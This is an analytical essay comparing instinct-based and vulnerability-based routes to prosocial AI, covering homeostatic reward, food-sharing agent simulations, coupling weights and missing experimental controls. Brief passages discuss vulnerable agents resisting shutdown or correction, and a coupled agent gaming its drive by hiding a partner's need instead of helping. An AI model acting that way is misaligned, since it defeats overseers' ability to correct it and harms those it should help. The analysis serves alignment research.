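# Testing two routes to prosocial AI: copied social instincts and engineered vulnerability

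## The two routes and what it means to test them

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another agent, such as feeding it, whatever the motive. People and many other animals show it readily, and some neuroscientists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) think machines could come to show it for similar reasons. Two such proposals have research programmes behind them. The instinct route is to work out how human social instincts operate and build similar drives into AI. The vulnerability route is to give AI needs that it can fail to meet, as an animal can fail to find food, and to derive care for others from those needs.

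Supporters of both routes hope to solve part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to act in line with human values as they grow more capable. Both programmes are young. The vulnerability route rests mostly on simulated agents with an energy level and a handful of possible actions, and the instinct route rests on a theory of the brain that draws much of its support from work on rodents. Both are a long way from a powerful AI system.

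### Reward, need and the body

Both proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that lead to the highest total score over time. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores.

Suppose a woman starts a job in an unfamiliar part of town and tries different streets for lunch. After two weeks she walks straight to the noodle bar, having learned through reinforcement learning. Her reward function is whatever made the noodles count as a success. It depends on the state of her body, so a bowl at one o'clock is welcome but another straight afterwards is not. Her body has to keep its energy, water and temperature within the range it needs to keep working, which is called homeostasis. She can tell she is hungry through interoception, her brain's sensing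 of her body's internal state.

Reinforcement learning theory usually takes the reward as given. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, objected that this leaves open how a brain constructs reward in the first place, and they offered an answer for bodily needs. Each regulated quantity has a setpoint, its ideal value. The drive is a number that measures how far the body is from its setpoints. An outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the drive down:

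reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) includes a positive scaling constant, β, and credits it to an earlier paper by Keramati and Gutkin. The 2014 paper has no β. The constant changes the size of the rewards but not which behaviour earns the most reward.

Give the office worker an energy setpoint of 10, and let her stand at 6 by lunchtime. If drive is simply the distance from the setpoint, hers is 4. A bowl of noodles adds 3 units, so her energy rises to 9 and her drive falls to 1. With β at 2, the reward is 2 × (4 − 1) = 6. A second bowl takes her to 12, which is past the setpoint, so her drive goes up from 1 to 2 and the reward is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. The food is the same and the sign has flipped. (Keramati and Gutkin also let the drive grow faster than the distance does, which makes the same bowl worth more to someone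 hungrier.)

They proved that an agent which maximises its total of such rewards also minimises its total deviation from the setpoints, provided that it discounts, meaning that it gives later rewards less weight. Suppose β is 1 and two agents start with a drive of 4 and end two steps later with a drive of 0. One eats at once and gets rewards of 4 and 0. The other lets its drive climb to 9 before eating and gets rewards of −5 and 9. Both totals are 4, so an agent that does not discount has no reason to avoid nearly starving. If the later reward is weighted by 0.9, the totals become 4 and 3.1, and the agent does better by eating at once.

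So the formula can give a machine a reason to look after itself, but it contains nothing about anyone else. The vulnerability route still has to get from self-concern to concern for others.

### The vulnerability route

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and his former student Kingson Man laid the groundwork in 2019. Crable's University of Southern California article, *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, reports their suggestion that an AI could treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and try to keep them in balance. Sensing those variables would not be enough. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* puts their point, an inner state matters to a robot only if the environment can damage it. Under Yoshida and Man's narrower definition, an agent is vulnerable when a worsening internal state makes it harder for the agent to correct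 that state. A low battery alone does not make a robot vacuum cleaner vulnerable in this sense, but the robot is vulnerable if its wheels slow down as the battery empties, because it may then not reach the charger.

*Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), a short article in *Science Robotics* by Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Damasio and Man, made the case for connecting this to the treatment of other people. The argument relies on a distinction between cognitive empathy, which is working out what someone else feels, and affective empathy, which is being moved by it, so that another's distress is distressing. In the experiments on this route, the terms have narrower meanings. Cognitive empathy is observing another agent's internal state without being affected by it, and affective empathy is having one's own drive raised by another agent's need.

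The argument is roughly that AI systems are gaining the power to make harmful and irreversible decisions, while work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing the appropriate response. A person who reads feelings accurately but shares none of them is called a sociopath, so Christov-Moore and colleagues conclude that current methods promote sociopathic behaviour. In their argument, the missing ingredient is affect, which an agent can have only if something can go well or badly for it, so an AI needs both vulnerability and full empathy. In Damasio's words, which Crable reports, it must act "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

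The comparison with sociopaths has some support as a description of current AI systems. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports standardised psychological tests on several language models. The large models beat human participants, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy, but large and small models alike scored well below people on affective empathy. These scores record only the models' answers, however, and are weak evidence about anything behind them. The comparison's description of sociopaths is better supported. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) cites a 2005 review by Blair, which found that people with psychopathic traits respond weakly to others' distress but can still represent what others think and feel. The same paper cautions that this does not settle what language models are doing, because they lack machinery for emotion entirely rather than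 having a blunted form of it.

A psychopath is dangerous because he lacks affective empathy and also wants things for himself. Without those wants, it is much less clear what the lack of empathy would lead to. According to Crable's article, the absence of self-interest makes matters worse, because human sociopaths at least fear the consequences for themselves, while an AI fears nothing. That may be right, but the vulnerability route would give machines the self-regarding wants that current systems arguably lack and rely on empathy to restrain them. If the empathy fails, the result looks more like a sociopath than current systems do.

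The engineered vulnerability route therefore depends heavily on vulnerability leading to empathy, and vulnerability alone may not be enough. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents with needs of their own shared food only when the programmers had made the partner's need part of the agent's own drive, which is called homeostatic coupling. In an earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man call the term for the partner's need "hypothetical" and infer that prosocial behaviour requires some motivation beyond the individual's own homeostasis.

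A more ambitious version tries to make care follow from the agent's situation. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) start from an agent that is mortal, meaning it can enter states from which it can never act again. To avoid those states over a long period, the agent should keep its options open. They call this maximising empowerment, the influence an agent's actions have over the variety of future states. Other agents can widen or narrow those options. An agent whose future depends on others therefore has reason to keep them functioning, and may come to treat a reliable partner as an extension of itself.

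The argument's weak point is its reliance on AI depending on people. The authors limit their claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings, and a very capable AI might not need people for long. They also admit that an agent with a motive to persist might resist being shut down or corrected. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more easily because they share our priorities. They propose exploring such questions in simulations where sensors wear out and actuators weaken as energy runs low, but they present no experiment of their own.

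### The instinct route

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, starts with the brain. He explained why in *My AGI safety research*, his review of the year's work at the end of 2024. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can.) Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out more or less random and learns from scratch during life. The Steering Subsystem includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, and Byrnes holds that the genes specify what it does in some detail. It houses the innate drives that make eating when hungry good and pain bad, which Byrnes compares to the reward function of a reinforcement-learning agent.

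Some of the drives are social, and Byrnes traces compassion, friendship and love to them, along with spite and the sense of fairness. He wants to explain these social drives in "legible pseudocode", a description clear enough for a programmer to follow. The explanation must also fit everyday behaviour, evolution and what neurons do.

The obstacle is that the Steering Subsystem seems too simple for the job. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. His shame comes largely from the Steering Subsystem, which has no concept of colleagues, admiration or science. The Learning Subsystem has these concepts, but it built them during his life from unlabelled patterns, so the genes could not specify in advance which neurons would represent which concept. Somehow the right learned pattern still triggers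 the right innate reaction. Byrnes has proposed a circuit that would do this for compassion and spite, though he says many details are still hazy.

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually build AGI along the lines of the brain, as model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and plans with it. The developers will have to write a reward function. In the early stages they can do what such researchers have always done, which is to try an obvious reward, watch the system exploit a loophole in it, switch it off, fix the problem and start again. Byrnes argues that this loop stops working with systems at or above human level, and that its failures become catastrophic. By then the developers would need a reward function and training environment that together produce real concern for people's welfare. The human brain is the obvious place to look for ideas,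 since people do sometimes care about each other's welfare for its own sake.

Much of this depends on which kind of algorithm leads to transformative AI. Byrnes guessed that the methods behind the language models of 2024 would level off before getting there, though he conceded that they had not levelled off yet. He also argued, more diplomatically, that nobody knows which kind of algorithm will succeed, so different researchers should prepare for different ones. The *Asterisk* essay is sympathetic, but describes the theory as far from validated in its details and says that the theory has little relevance to AI safety if large language models turn out to be enough.

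The two routes overlap, since both are proposals about what to write in the reward function. Byrnes counts hunger among the drives of the Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus, and Keramati and Gutkin also place the regulation of bodily needs in the hypothalamus. But a social instinct could in principle go into a machine with no body, whereas the vulnerability route builds everything else on the machine's own exposure to harm. A danger specific to the instinct route is that copying human drives wholesale copies spite along with compassion.

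### Four questions for every experiment

Experiments on these proposals range from toy simulations to surgery on mouse brains, and four questions make them easier to compare.

1. *Can anyone run the experiment with present tools?* A simulation of two agents and some food needs only a computer. Recording what every cell group in the hypothalamus and brainstem does is another matter: Byrnes counts hundreds of these tiny groups, most of them unmeasured when he wrote.

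2. *What result would count against the hypothesis?* Keramati and Gutkin supply a good example. On a rival theory, animals prepare for a coming need only by reflex, for instance by shivering at a signal that predicts cold. On theirs, an animal could also learn to press a lever for warmth when the signal comes. If animals shivered but never learned to press, their theory would be in trouble. It is much harder to say what would refute the claim that shared vulnerability *can* lead to care, because a supporter can always blame a failed simulation on the wrong environment.

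3. *Does the experiment isolate the proposed cause?* If an agent has a fragile body and also a term in its drive for its partner's need, and it helps, then either could be responsible, or both together. Someone has to remove each in turn and leave everything else alone. A lesion, the deliberate disabling of one part of a brain or a program, serves the same purpose.

4. *How far does the result bear on capable AI?* Byrnes's own argument sets a high bar here. If reward functions that work in weak systems tend to fail in strong ones, then success in a weak system is the kind of evidence that he has most reason to distrust.

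### Three claims that need different evidence

Three claims need separate evidence: that a mechanism can produce helping, that animals help because of it, and that it would make a powerful AI safe. It is easy to infer the later claims from the earlier ones.

A simulation can show little more than that a mechanism is able to produce helping, and several mechanisms may be able to. Homeostatic coupling is one. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues describe another, from work on agents whose only aim is to keep their future actions and states as varied as possible. When the programmers included a simulated pet in what such an agent represents, the agent gave up some of its own freedom of action so that the pet could move more, although its objective did not include the pet's good. Both designs produce something like helping, so we cannot learn from a simulation which of them animals use, if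 either.

Finding out what the brain computes requires studying animals, and a match between a model and their behaviour is only a start. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received alcohol injections after a distinctive cue. The alcohol lowered their body temperature on the first day, but the effect faded over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, as though their bodies were counteracting the drop that alcohol would have caused. The homeostatic model reproduces this pattern, but a theory of learned reflexes might too, so experimenters also have to record from the cells involved and switch them on and off.

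Even a complete account of the animal mechanism would not settle whether it would make an AI safe. The *Asterisk* essay grants that a perfect understanding of how the human brain is steered might not carry over to a superintelligence. People have the full set of social instincts, yet some people are cruel, particularly when they have power over others who cannot retaliate. A direct test of safety would have to give a capable system that kind of power, in a situation where it gains by harming people and loses something by helping them, and then vary only the drive in question.

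## Simulated agents that share food

The main experiments on the vulnerability route take their layout from a study of monkeys. In the 1990s the primatologist Frans de Waal put pairs of brown capuchins in a test chamber divided by a mesh partition and gave food to one of them at a time. The owner could have eaten at the far end of the chamber, but it often sat next to the mesh, and the other monkey reached through for pieces the owner was holding or had dropped. De Waal and Berger (2000) call this "facilitated taking" because the owner makes it possible by coming over.

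The monkeys' generosity was limited, and none of them was starving, since they had as much monkey chow as they wanted. De Waal (2000), in *Attitudinal reciprocity in food sharing among brown capuchin monkeys*, reports that active giving, in which the owner approaches and pushes food through the mesh, made up 0.3% of the transfers in his records of 9,896 food interactions. Owners usually ate most of the food themselves. They also carried more large pieces to the mesh when the other side was empty than when a partner sat there, so they were, if anything, more careful around a partner. Sharing was also reciprocal. When de Waal tested 16 pairs of females six times each, the two females' sharing rose and fell together from one test to the next. He suggests that memory plays a part, and that each monkey mirrors the other's attitude.

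Yoshida and Man kept the mesh but changed nearly everything else in a 2024 workshop paper and, with further experiments, in their 2025 conference paper. In their simplest simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has access to the food and makes all the decisions. The other, the Partner, cannot act, so it can never return a favour. When the Possessor gives food away, it does so deliberately and goes without a meal that turn. De Waal almost never saw this kind of giving, so the simulation can show what makes an artificial agent give but offers little evidence about why capuchins share.

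### Eat or pass

Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every time step, an agent at High has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, and it stays there until it gets food. The Possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends and the world resets.

Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

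- *None*: it senses only its own energy, and only its own energy affects its drive.
- *Cognitive*: it also observes the Partner's energy, but its drive is still entirely its own.
- *Affective*: it cannot observe the Partner's energy, but its drive is its own drive plus 0.5 times the Partner's. The 0.5 is the coupling weight, w.
- *Full*: it observes the Partner's energy and has the coupled drive.

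All four used the same small neural network and learning algorithm, with 20 training runs for each condition. Success meant keeping both agents alive for as long as possible, up to 2,000 steps. The none and cognitive agents rarely passed food, and their episodes did not get longer with training. The affective and full agents kept both themselves and the Partner alive. The affective agents fed the Partner often, whether or not it needed food, while the full agents were more likely to pass food when the Partner was Low.

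Before running their simulations, Yoshida and Man pointed out that a Possessor with only its own drive should always eat, because passing always puts it at risk of dropping to Low. They do not calculate how much coupling it takes to change this, but readers can work it out by hand from their numbers. They give each state a desirability, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low, and define the drive as the negative natural logarithm of the desirability. The drive is therefore 0.05 at High and 3.00 at Low.

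Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. Reward is proportional to the fall in drive, and the drive beforehand is the same whatever the Possessor does, so the better action is the one that leaves the lower drive afterwards:

- EAT: 0.05 + 3.00w. The Possessor is certain to be High, and the Partner remains Low.
- PASS: (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 3.00) + 0.05w = 0.345 + 0.05w. The Possessor has a 0.1 chance of going Low, and the Partner is now High.

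Passing is better when 0.295 is less than 2.95w, which means when w is above 0.1. This threshold equals the chance of losing energy because passing exposes the Possessor to a one-in-ten chance of a drop and is certain to reverse a drop of the same size in the Partner. At the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man chose, passing leaves a much lower drive than eating, 0.37 compared with 1.55.

By the same calculation, if both agents are High or both are Low, the Possessor does better by eating unless w is above 1. When w is 0.5, it should therefore pass the food only when it is High and the Partner is Low, which is roughly what the full agents learned to do. An affective agent has to guess the Partner's state. If it is High, it should pass whenever the chance that the Partner is Low is greater than one in nine. This low threshold would explain why it gives away so much surplus food.

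In the actual training, agents count rewards more than one step ahead, which favours passing even more. A Partner that has just eaten stays High for ten steps on average, while a Possessor that drops to Low can eat on the next step. With Yoshida and Man's discount factor of 0.99, the threshold falls to about 0.01, ignoring the rule that ends the episode. Their choice of drive therefore nearly guaranteed the basic result. The training also showed that an ordinary learning algorithm can find the helpful policy.

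The failure of the uncoupled agents is less informative than it looks, because their reward formula does not treat death as a loss. The episode ends when *either* agent starves, so a Possessor that neglects its Partner also ends its own life. But an agent earns reward only when its drive falls, so a Possessor that is High and stays High earns zero at every step and loses nothing when the episode ends. An agent that also received a small reward for each step of life would have a selfish reason to feed the Partner without any coupling, much as Christov-Moore and colleagues predict for agents whose futures depend on one another. Yoshida and Man did not try this, so their result counts against the idea that managing one's own needs produces helping, but not against the idea that wanting to survive does when survival depends on someone else.

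### Fetching and carrying

The other two worlds make helping harder. The grid world is a row of five squares, with the food at the right end and the Partner stuck at the left. The Possessor has to pick up food and then either eat it or carry it to the Partner. Energy is now a continuous quantity with a setpoint of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, and the drive is the square of the energy. The episode ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1.

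In the field world, both agents roam a two-dimensional space, and either can gather, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move until the other feeds it. At each step, each agent also has a 0.0005 probability of an accident that drops its energy to −0.7. In one sequence from the affective condition, an agent collects a pellet, returns to its stranded partner and feeds it, and the partner starts moving again. In both worlds, agents in the none and cognitive conditions again did not learn to help.

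Of the three worlds, only the field contains vulnerability as Yoshida and Man define it, where the worse an agent's state gets, the harder it is to correct. In the other two, a hungry Possessor acts just as well as a fed one until the episode ends. The field is also the only world where a partner could repay help, so the uncoupled agents' failure there is the most interesting negative result in the two papers.

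Even so, it is a weak test of enlightened self-interest. Each agent had an accident about once every 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of its value, so the agents had almost no reason to look after a future rescuer. They also shared one set of network weights, so none had to deal with a partner that took food without ever giving any.

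### Reading a partner's hunger

In these experiments the programmers gave the Possessor the Partner's exact energy level, either as an observation or as part of its drive. Real animals have to work out another animal's energy level from its behaviour. The 2025 paper adds a way to learn this.

Each agent has an "expression", a set of five numbers that the other agent can see. A fixed neural network with random weights produces the expression from the agent's energy. The network is identical in both agents, on the assumption that members of a species express their states in similar ways. The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can learn to infer energy from expression, using a component that Yoshida and Man call the self-decoder. It then applies the self-decoder to the Partner's expression to estimate the Partner's energy, calculates a drive from that estimate, and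 adds half of that drive to its own.

Similarly, a man who goes quiet when he is hungry can guess that a quiet friend is hungry too and suggest lunch. This works as long as his friend is like him, but not if she goes quiet when she is happy.

Here the agent's own needs help it learn to recognise need in others, because an agent whose energy never changed would have no examples to learn from. The motive to act on that need still comes from the coupling. A programmer could also train a decoder on labelled examples of other agents' states, without giving the agent any needs of its own.

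Yoshida and Man tested the decoder in the grid world with 20 runs per condition. They added the Partner's expression to the Possessor's observations, either raw or decoded, and compared trained decoders with decoders left at their random starting weights. The figures are average episode lengths in steps, and the spreads appear to be 95% confidence intervals.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
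|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Cognitive, decoded expression | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded expression | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

The cognitive agents' scores are about what they would be if the Partner never ate. Without food, a Partner that starts at the setpoint loses 0.003 per step and reaches −1 after 333 steps. With a trained decoder, episodes lasted six to eight times as long for the affective and full agents as for the cognitive agents. Full agents did better than affective ones on average, but the intervals overlap, so it is unclear whether observing the Partner adds much to survival in this world.

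In the right-hand column, the coupled agents with an untrained decoder kept both parties alive roughly three to five times as long as the cognitive agents did, even though an untrained decoder has never learned which expression goes with which energy level. Yoshida and Man had not expected this. It did not happen in the food-sharing world, so they suspect that it has to do with energy being continuous, and they call for more experiments.

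Luck may explain this, because even a random decoder's output changes as the Partner gets hungrier. In some runs, feeding the Partner will happen to lower the false drive, and the Possessor will learn to feed it. In other runs, feeding will raise the false drive, which gives the Possessor an incentive to keep the Partner hungry. The spreads fit this explanation. If ±802 is a confidence interval over 20 runs, individual runs had a standard deviation of about 1,700 steps around a mean of 1,125, which suggests a mixture of early deaths and very long lives. Plotting the 20 runs separately would help to test this.

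### A controller that anyone can inspect

The researchers who produced this evidence overlap with those who proposed the theory. Man co-wrote the *Science Robotics* article that called for artificial empathy. Yoshida's personal website, *Verum factum*, lists a consultancy with the "Preventing Sociopathic Robots" team at the Institute for Advanced Consciousness Studies, where several co-authors of the embodiment paper work. Such overlap is normal in a small field, but it makes an outside test valuable. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) provides one. Sanyal, an engineer working alone and without funding, rebuilt the comparison in a very different kind of agent rather than rerunning the original.

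The agent does not learn, and Sanyal wrote its equations by hand so that readers can follow every step from the partner's hunger to the agent's choice. Energy runs from 0 to 1, and distress is how far energy falls below a setpoint. The agent's coupled distress is its own distress plus its partner's multiplied by a weight, λ. Coupled distress affects several internal variables, including "arousal" and "valence", a rough measure of how well things are going for the agent. The agent simulates possible sequences of actions and picks the one that leaves its own variables in the best condition. Sanyal also removed a rule from Yoshida and Man's design that ended the agent's episode when its partner died.

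In the simplest task, the agent has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and its partner has an energy of 0.20. An exact calculation shows that the agent switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. Passing leaves the agent with less energy than eating would. If it eats, it ends at 0.79 and its partner at 0.19, whereas if it passes the food, it ends at 0.54 and its partner at 0.44.

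This threshold is about nine times the one-step threshold in Yoshida and Man's world, probably because the giver loses more by sharing. In Yoshida and Man's world, a Possessor at High that gives food away runs a one-in-ten risk. In Sanyal's task, the food is worth about 0.25 to whichever agent eats it, so the giver loses that amount for certain, and its partner's distress has to count for nearly as much as its own before it will share. The coupling weight therefore doesn't measure how caring an agent is, since a weight that produces reliable helping in one situation may produce none in another.

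A longer task supports this. The agent starts in the middle of a corridor with food at the left end, its partner at the right end and a hazard between them. Without coupling, the agent fetches the food and eats it, but with coupling it carries the food across and hands it over at step 9. Helping lowers the agent's final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises its partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal calls this a rescue, meaning only that the partner's energy rose above its starting level.

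Lesion experiments provide the best causal evidence in either project. The planner and the available actions stayed the same throughout. The agent kept helping after a sham lesion, which changes nothing relevant, but stopped in both tasks when the coupling was switched off. It also stopped in both when the coupling was given a wrong value for the partner's energy, which shows that the agent was responding to the partner's condition and not merely to an extra source of distress.

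Sanyal tested coupling weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 in increasingly harsh conditions by raising the metabolic load, which changes how much energy agents use to live and move and how much energy food provides. At low load, helping appeared at weights of 0.25 and above, though the burden on the helper rose sharply at a weight of 1. At medium and high load, no weight led to a rescue. Sanyal treats this as a limit on what is feasible, but a help rate of zero could also mean that a rescue was possible and the planner scored it below other actions. Searching all the action sequences for any that saves the partner would distinguish the two explanations. Conditions are easier in Yoshida and Man's grid, where each agent needs one meal about every 33 steps and a delivery with the walk back takes ten.

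Sanyal ran each condition under 64 random seeds, and all runs within a condition gave the same result. The tasks contain no randomness, as Sanyal explains, so the repeats only check that none was introduced by mistake and do not count as separate evidence. The finding that observation alone has no effect also follows from the design, because the partner's energy does not affect the agent's score when λ = 0. Sanyal acknowledges this and says that observation might support helping in richer systems.

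### Coupling and social reward

Sanyal argues that coupling is "not just a relabeled social reward bonus", in reply to the possible objection that the agents were simply rewarded for helping and showed little empathy. On this view, a bonus would add a separate term for the partner's welfare to the agent's objective. In Sanyal's controller, the partner's distress disturbs the agent's own regulation before any planning, and the agent then plans only to regulate its own state. Cutting that connection ends the helping but leaves the rest of the planner unchanged.

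For Yoshida and Man's agents the sceptic is right, as a line of algebra shows. Reward is β times the fall in drive, and the coupled drive is a sum, so the reward splits in two:

reward = β × (fall in own drive) + wβ × (fall in the Partner's drive)

The right-hand term is a social reward, a bonus for reducing the Partner's need. A learning algorithm receives only the total, so it would learn the same behaviour if a programmer had added the same bonus without having homeostasis in mind. The coupling does determine the size of the bonus, which grows with the Partner's need and disappears once the Partner has had enough. This is a better design than a flat reward per meal, which would encourage overfeeding.

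Sanyal's own case is harder to judge. One of the four components of the agent's score, the "body-budget error", is the coupled distress itself. The score subtracts 0.4 times this error, so this component lowers it by 0.4λ for each unit of the partner's distress. That looks very like the partner-welfare term that Sanyal says is absent, but it has little effect on the score for passing food. Raising λ from 0 to 0.95 moves that score, relative to the score for eating, from −0.400 to 0.077. The body-budget error accounts for 0.019 of this 0.477 increase, and valence accounts for 0.400. Valence also depends on the coupled distress, so the partner's hunger still lowers the agent's score, though less directly.

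The lesions cannot show whether coupling differs from an ordinary bonus, because deleting a bonus would abolish helping just as thoroughly. A comparison that Sanyal describes in an equation but does not run could settle the question. One controller would have the coupling and another would have an explicit welfare bonus, sized so that both help equally often in a familiar task. The experimenter would then change the load, the agent's own energy and the length of the corridor. If the two controllers still behaved alike, "coupling" would be a name for a kind of bonus. They might behave differently, because coupled distress goes through variables that persist from one moment to the next and affect everything the agent does. An agent with a starving partner might, for example, become more cautious or worse at an unrelated task.

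When an agent has to estimate its partner's need from outward signs, as in the decoder experiments, it can lower its drive either by feeding its partner or by distorting the estimate. The agents in these worlds have no way to look away. But if the Possessor could close a shutter over the mesh, and doing so reduced the estimated need to zero, a coupled agent would have an incentive to close it and eat without sharing. A bonus based on the partner's actual energy would not create this incentive.

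### The control that nobody ran

Christov-Moore and colleagues call Yoshida and Man's result the most directly relevant support for their account of care. But they want an agent to care about others because of the conditions it lives under, "not as an externally imposed value". The simulated agents had needs, could fail to meet them, and depended on each other's survival, yet they did not help until the designers wrote the partner's need into the drive. The result therefore challenges their account of where care comes from at least as much as it supports it. Their example of the agent with a simulated pet supports the account better, since that agent's objective contained no term for another's need.

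Two ingredients are in play, and the experiments vary only one of them:

| | Partner's need in the drive | Partner's need left out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has its own needs | Helps | Does not help |
| Agent has no needs | Not tested | Not tested |

The missing control is the bottom left cell. The experimenter would take the affective or full agent, hold its energy at the setpoint so that it can never go hungry, and delete its own drive from the formula. Everything else would stay the same, including the network, the training and the coupling weight. If this agent helps as well as the original, the original's own needs were not what made it help. Yoshida and Man have released their code, and so has Sanyal, so the experiment would take little more than an afternoon's editing and some computer time.

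One can work out the best policy in the food-sharing world without running it. The Possessor's reason not to pass food is that it might lose energy. Without that risk, the threshold for w falls from 0.1 to 0, so any positive w is enough. In this world, an agent with no needs should therefore pass food more readily than a vulnerable one, whose coupling has to overcome its vulnerability.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this control in a different setting. Its agents have no bodies and play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the other's expected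 payoff and the remaining weight to its own. Learning to predict their opponents did not make agents with λ at 0 cooperate more. When both agents had a high enough λ, they settled into steady cooperation. So a weight on the partner's outcomes can produce cooperation between agents with no bodily needs, although here too the designers set the weight.

The game also shows how a caring agent can be exploited. Over a single round, the payoffs imply that an agent with λ above 0.4 scores higher under its own weighting by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5 × (1 − λ), which is lower once λ passes 0.4. Against a defector, the threshold is only 0.2. If the other player has λ at 0, it can defect every time and collect 5 points a round while the caring agent gets none. Albarracin and colleagues found that the more empathic agent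 was systematically exploited when the weights were very unequal. Regard for its own needs might protect an agent from this, and that is one of the more plausible uses of vulnerability, but it would not make the agent kinder.

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) tried the opposite manipulation, keeping the social behaviour and removing the bodily stakes. They used homeostatic reinforcement learning and cite Yoshida and Man's agents as a forerunner. Their agent has a body that can fail permanently, and it learns how different ways of speaking affect a partner's willingness to protect it. When they reset the body so that damage no longer lasted, the agent's words still influenced the partner but no longer affected the agent's future survival. This is the right kind of intervention, since it removes lasting harm and leaves the rest of the system in place. However, the outcome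 was speech that wins protection for the speaker, and an agent with needs can learn what influences others and use that knowledge without caring about them.

A supporter of the vulnerability route could accept that an invulnerable agent would pass food perfectly well in these worlds and still argue that its care would be shallow. It might fail to recognise a kind of need it had never had, or stop helping when the situation no longer resembled its training. The control could test both predictions. The experimenter would train vulnerable and invulnerable agents with the same coupling until they helped equally well with hunger, then give the partner a new problem, such as overheating, that the vulnerable agents had experienced but never seen in another agent. Both groups would need the same chance to learn what overheating looks like, or the vulnerable agents might do better simply because they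 had more data.

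## Robots and networks with needs of their own

In Yoshida and Man's worlds, hunger is a number that the program lowers as time passes. The original idea was more physical. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials that can tear, with embedded sensors to detect the damage. They wanted to start by "paradoxically, introducing vulnerability", as quoted from their paper by the entertainment website Nerdist, whereas an engineer who wants a robot to last would normally give it more armour.

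### Skin that can tear

A suitable material already existed, a rubbery composite filled with droplets of liquid metal (Markvicka, 2019). When something crushes, cracks or punctures the composite, the droplets near the damage burst and form paths that conduct electricity. A circuit can detect these paths as they form and trigger a movement or send a message. A robot hand covered in this material could, in principle, start pulling away from a nail while the nail was still going in.

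Such a sensor detects a tear but gives the robot no reason to avoid one. Man and Damasio therefore wanted the robot to regulate its own condition, as an animal does. They argued that this would motivate it and give it a way to evaluate its own behaviour. In their view, the information it processed would then mean something to it, so that a nail, for example, would be a threat as well as a shape in a camera image. They left open whether the robot would ever feel anything, but expected it to behave better even if it only acted as though it did.

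In the software version that Crable describes, the AI's "health" would worsen when it did something undesirable and recover when it did something good. (Damasio has a US patent on the idea, though Crable writes that AI with built-in vulnerability may be some way off.) The programmers would decide what harms the AI. They could make its health fall whenever it deceives someone, but that would just be a way of penalising deception, which developers can already do without giving the system a body.

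If a robot has a real skin, nobody has to define what counts as damage to it. But a body gives the robot a stake only in its own condition. A knife that cuts a person leaves the robot's skin intact, so designers would still have to connect the robot's condition to anyone else's.

### A network that its own mistakes can harm

In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software. *Need is All You Need* describes a neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits and whose ability to learn is at risk. The vulnerable variable is the learning rate, which sets how far the network adjusts its connections after each example. The network barely learns if the rate is too low, and if it is too high, each new example can wipe out what the network learned from earlier ones.

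The digits can raise or lower the network's learning rate, much as food or poison affects an animal. The network regulates this rate using its own classifications, so it needs to recognise the digits correctly. Suppose that 3s raise the rate and 8s lower it. A network that mistakes an 8 for a 3 will lower the rate to offset the rise it expects, but the 8 will lower it further, and the network will learn too slowly. It will then take longer to stop confusing 3s with 8s. The network is vulnerable in Yoshida and Man's sense because its mistakes can impair its ability to learn.

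The network's main reported advantage is in adapting to concept shift, a change over time in which labels go with which images. There is a fairly ordinary explanation for why a network handicapped by its designers could have this advantage. A sudden run of mistakes is a good sign that the labels have changed, and a network whose mistakes disturb its learning rate may start learning faster just when it needs to. A programmer could get the same effect by making an ordinary network raise its learning rate whenever its errors increased. Comparing the two networks would show whether vulnerability does anything more than adjust the learning rate.

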